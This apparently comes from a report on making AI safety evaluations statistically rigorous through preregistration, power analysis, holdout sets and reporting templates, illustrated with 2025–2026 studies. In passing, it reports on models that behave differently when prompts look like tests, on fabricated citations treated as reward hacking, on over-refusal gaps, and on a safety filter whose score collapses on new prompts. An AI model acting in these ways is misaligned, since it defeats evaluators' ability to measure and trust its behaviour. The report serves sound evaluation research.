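Evaluators who follow Vaccaro's template provide the full text of every prompt, but publishing the prompts would ruin a hidden test. They can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the prompt file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a registered study of invented references, published a hash of its archived plan so that readers could detect changes.

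### Registered evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The clearest example is a test of a dangerous capability, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The registered main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group did (p = 0.759).

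Other analyses looked more worrying. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with language models successfully grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). A later statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers could have led with the cell result if they had chosen the main outcome afterwards. Instead, they reported the registered outcome first and labelled the combined analysis post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the data.

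A finding is confirmatory if it answers a question in the preregistered plan, so its p-value has the usual meaning. Other findings are exploratory and suggest questions for the next study. The trial's main result is confirmatory, but so few people finished that the interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which doesn't rule out a serious effect.

For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) registered eight hypotheses about medical answers that cause harm by omitting vital information. The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot. Gringras discloses this and also reports a registered version of one test. All six models showed significant harm from omissions in the published analysis, while five did in the registered version (p = 0.08 for the sixth). Without the plan, readers would have had no reason to ask for the second result.

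IatroBench also shows why a plan needs a single decision rule. For cases where caution was the right response, Gringras registered a target of at most 1 for the average omission score and a limit of 1.5 for the top of its confidence interval. The average was 1.15 and the top of the interval was 1.37, so the result missed the target but met the limit.

A registered study can still be too small. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients than from doctors. With only five models, the correlation had to exceed 0.9 to be significant, and it was 0.10.

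*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is more open about statistical power. It measures whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and plans 480 items to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power. A pilot suggested that one refusal comparison would need 884 items. The paper plans either to add items for that comparison or to treat its result as suggestive. Choosing between these options in advance would be stricter.

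*Qistas* (2026), a fairness test in Arabic, requires an effect to appear in two complete runs. One of its registered hypotheses is that refusals differ between Modern Standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic. Each model answers every item three times per run, and the hypothesis counts as supported only if an exact McNemar test with Holm's correction is significant in both runs. If both runs use the same items, the second helps rule out a result caused by chance variation in the answers, but not one caused by the choice of items.

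### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro also cites three later studies that found that preregistered research tends to report smaller effects and more null results than other research.

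Preregistration could explain this pattern by reducing selective reporting, but researchers choose whether to register. Those who do may also run larger studies or test less likely hypotheses, and either could produce the same pattern. Vaccaro reports that the main US registry for medicine has over half a million entries, so registration is common, but the count doesn't measure how well it works. The case for preregistering safety tests therefore rests more on the statistics of choosing among results than on measured benefits in other fields.

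### Objections

A fixed plan can't list harms that nobody has foreseen, but Vaccaro argues that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. For a safety test, the plan should limit what a developer claims, not what it investigates. If testers unexpectedly find a new way to obtain dangerous help, the developer can delay the release immediately. It needs a registered follow-up only to claim that the problem is rare or that a new version has fixed it.

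A company may also update a model during testing without changing its name. Vaccaro's template therefore records the exact version and access date, and Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive every input and output. An evaluator can also alternate between the two models throughout the test and repeat a small set of prompts at the end. The evaluator should specify in the plan how large a change in the repeated answers would void the run. A developer testing its own model can freeze it instead.

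The most serious problem is that a developer can run the test privately and register it afterwards, which dates alone can't rule out. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of language models used for optimisation, dated its own plans without an outside registry. In one of its experiments, the first paid call came 69 seconds after registration, though ten earlier pilot calls only checked the software. The registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) disclosed that one model's accuracy on two tests had already been seen. Vaccaro's template calls for a history of pilot tests and a statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest developer could lie about both.

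Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger safeguard. Researchers register a plan to use the next suitable model released by any of several companies, so they can't have tried that model beforehand. To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues ran 11 prompt set-ups with 20 models on two tasks with no real effect. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other.

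As a baseline, 140 of the 184 usable results on the second task (76%) showed no false effect. A set-up that had produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next 73% of the time, which is about the same rate. This suggests that tuning on older models gave a researcher almost no advantage. But many of the false effects were probably noise, since a result counted as one if it was 3 points above 50% on 100 items, where the standard error is 5 points. A prompt that strongly biased every model would produce false effects on later models more often.

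A developer can't use this method for its own new model because the developer has access to the model before anyone else. It can get the same protection by using prompts it has never seen, so an outside group draws the prompts in the example plan.

Preregistration may also slow releases. Thomas and colleagues calculate a median wait of 10.3 days for the next suitable model, but a developer with a finished model and hidden prompts doesn't have to wait. Most of the extra time goes into writing new prompts and checking answers, which a careful test needs anyway. A developer can also register one plan and reuse it for each release with new prompts. A plan may still commit the developer to an analysis that later looks worse than an alternative. Vaccaro accepts this drawback and allows changes that researchers disclose and justify.

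### What papers and developers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes this as the share that ran statistical tests, but some of these papers may have given only error bars. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any randomly chosen items, although the usual confidence intervals treat the items as a random sample.

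Developers' own safety reports may be no better. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, including the Claude 2 card, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine disclosures described how related the trials were.

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a test that found no failures. The table shows its essentials, filled in for a hypothetical AdvBench run with no failures.

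| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and method | Plain harmful requests from a fixed public list |
| What counts as one trial | One prompt |
| Trials and failures | 520 and 0 |
| Answers per prompt | 1 |
| Related prompts | Families of 10, with a correlation of 0.1 |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 0.57%, or 0.82% after allowing for the families |
| Failure rate the test was meant to detect | 1%. A model with this rate would have a clean run 2.6% of the time |
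| Claim the result supports | The model fails fewer than 0.82% of prompts like these |

Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test. Kaur's template has no field for the grader's error rates, which can matter more than anything else in the table. A report should add those rates and a separate count of technical errors. A report that compares two models should also give both discordant counts (the number of items only the first model passed and the number only the second passed).

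Kaur also wants developers to register their harm categories, target failure rates, sampling and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. But they have to register these before testing the model, because a developer that has seen the results can choose criteria to suit them.

### Official guidance

Regulators increasingly rely on benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Official guidance on running and reporting benchmarks is recent and mostly voluntary.

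In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, and took comments on it until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results.

A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), followed in February. It separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second quantity has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. The document recommends that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating and what they assume. A claim that one model is safer than another also covers prompts outside the benchmark, so it needs the wider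 interval.

In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, issued its own guide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators of leading models to check whether a benchmark is saturated. It also recommends comparing automated grading with human judgements and recording every change to the test procedure. However, it excludes refusal tests, studies of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Evaluators whose model gets a 99% refusal score can use the guide's general advice, but they won't find guidance on what the score means.

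### Six remedies applied to five failures

The next two tables show whether each remedy would have exposed five problems described in earlier sections. These answers are inferences from the published cases, since nobody has tested the remedies on them experimentally. The first table covers remedies that need only calculations.

| Case | Confidence intervals | Power calculation | Correction for many tests |
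|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: public scores up to 16 points above scores on matched new questions | No. A model keeps its advantage each time it answers the same questions | No. It would only have shown that the check with older models was too small | No. The drops were too large to come from picking lucky results |
| Safety filter: 91.0% on public prompts, 33.8% on new ones | No. An interval of about 89% to 92% would have made the public score look more trustworthy | No. Even a small test can detect a 57-point drop | No. It matters only for ranking the ten filters |
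| Chatbot Arena: up to 27 private variants | Partly. Wide intervals show that small leads mean little, but the winner's interval surrounds an inflated score | No. It can't reveal how many variants a provider tried | Yes, if the provider discloses the number |
| SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and leaked answers | No. Intervals don't cover errors in the test itself | No. More problems of the same kind would have the same faults | No. Picking the top scorer adds only about 1 point |
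| Deliberative alignment: o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes. The interval for the over-refusal gap runs from about −1 to 9 points | Yes. With separate samples of 250 prompts, a true 4-point gap is detectable only about a third of the time | No. The significant result survives correction, and the over-refusal result was never significant |

The other three remedies need new data or a plan made in advance.

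| Case | Protected holdout | Fresh test set | Preregistration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Yes. A hidden half, chosen at random, would have matched the public half in difficulty | Yes. New questions exposed the inflation, but uncertainty about their difficulty blurs its size | No. A test plan can't show what a model saw in training |
| Safety filter | Partly. Hidden prompts in the same style would reveal memorisation but not dependence on that style | Yes. New prompts exposed the drop but not its cause | No. But a plan to score harmful and harmless prompts separately would have avoided LlamaGuard's misleading drop |
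| Chatbot Arena | Partly. It works only if a provider can't test every variant on it | Yes. New votes on the released variant outweigh the early luck | Yes, if the site makes providers register every variant publicly before testing |
| SWE-bench Verified | Partly. Hidden problems are harder to leak but can have the same faulty tests | Partly. New problems avoid old leaks, but people still have to check them for faults | No, unless the plan includes an audit of the problems that strong models fail |
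| Deliberative alignment | No. The weaknesses were sample size and grading | Partly. New prompts would help by enlarging the sample | Partly. It would have settled whether human or automated marking decided the result |

A holdout also has to be large enough to detect inflated scores. If TruthfulQA had kept half of its 817 questions private, comparing scores on the two halves would have had 80% power to detect a drop of about 10 points. That would probably have caught a drop as large as GPT-4's 11 points, but not inflation of one or two points.

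Intervals and power calculations fully expose only the o1 comparison, where a small sample was a large part of the problem. They would probably do better on a more representative set of failures. Researchers noticed the TruthfulQA and safety-filter problems because scores fell sharply on new prompts. A one-point gain due to luck would not cause such a sharp drop, and it is probably the more common mistake on a saturated benchmark.
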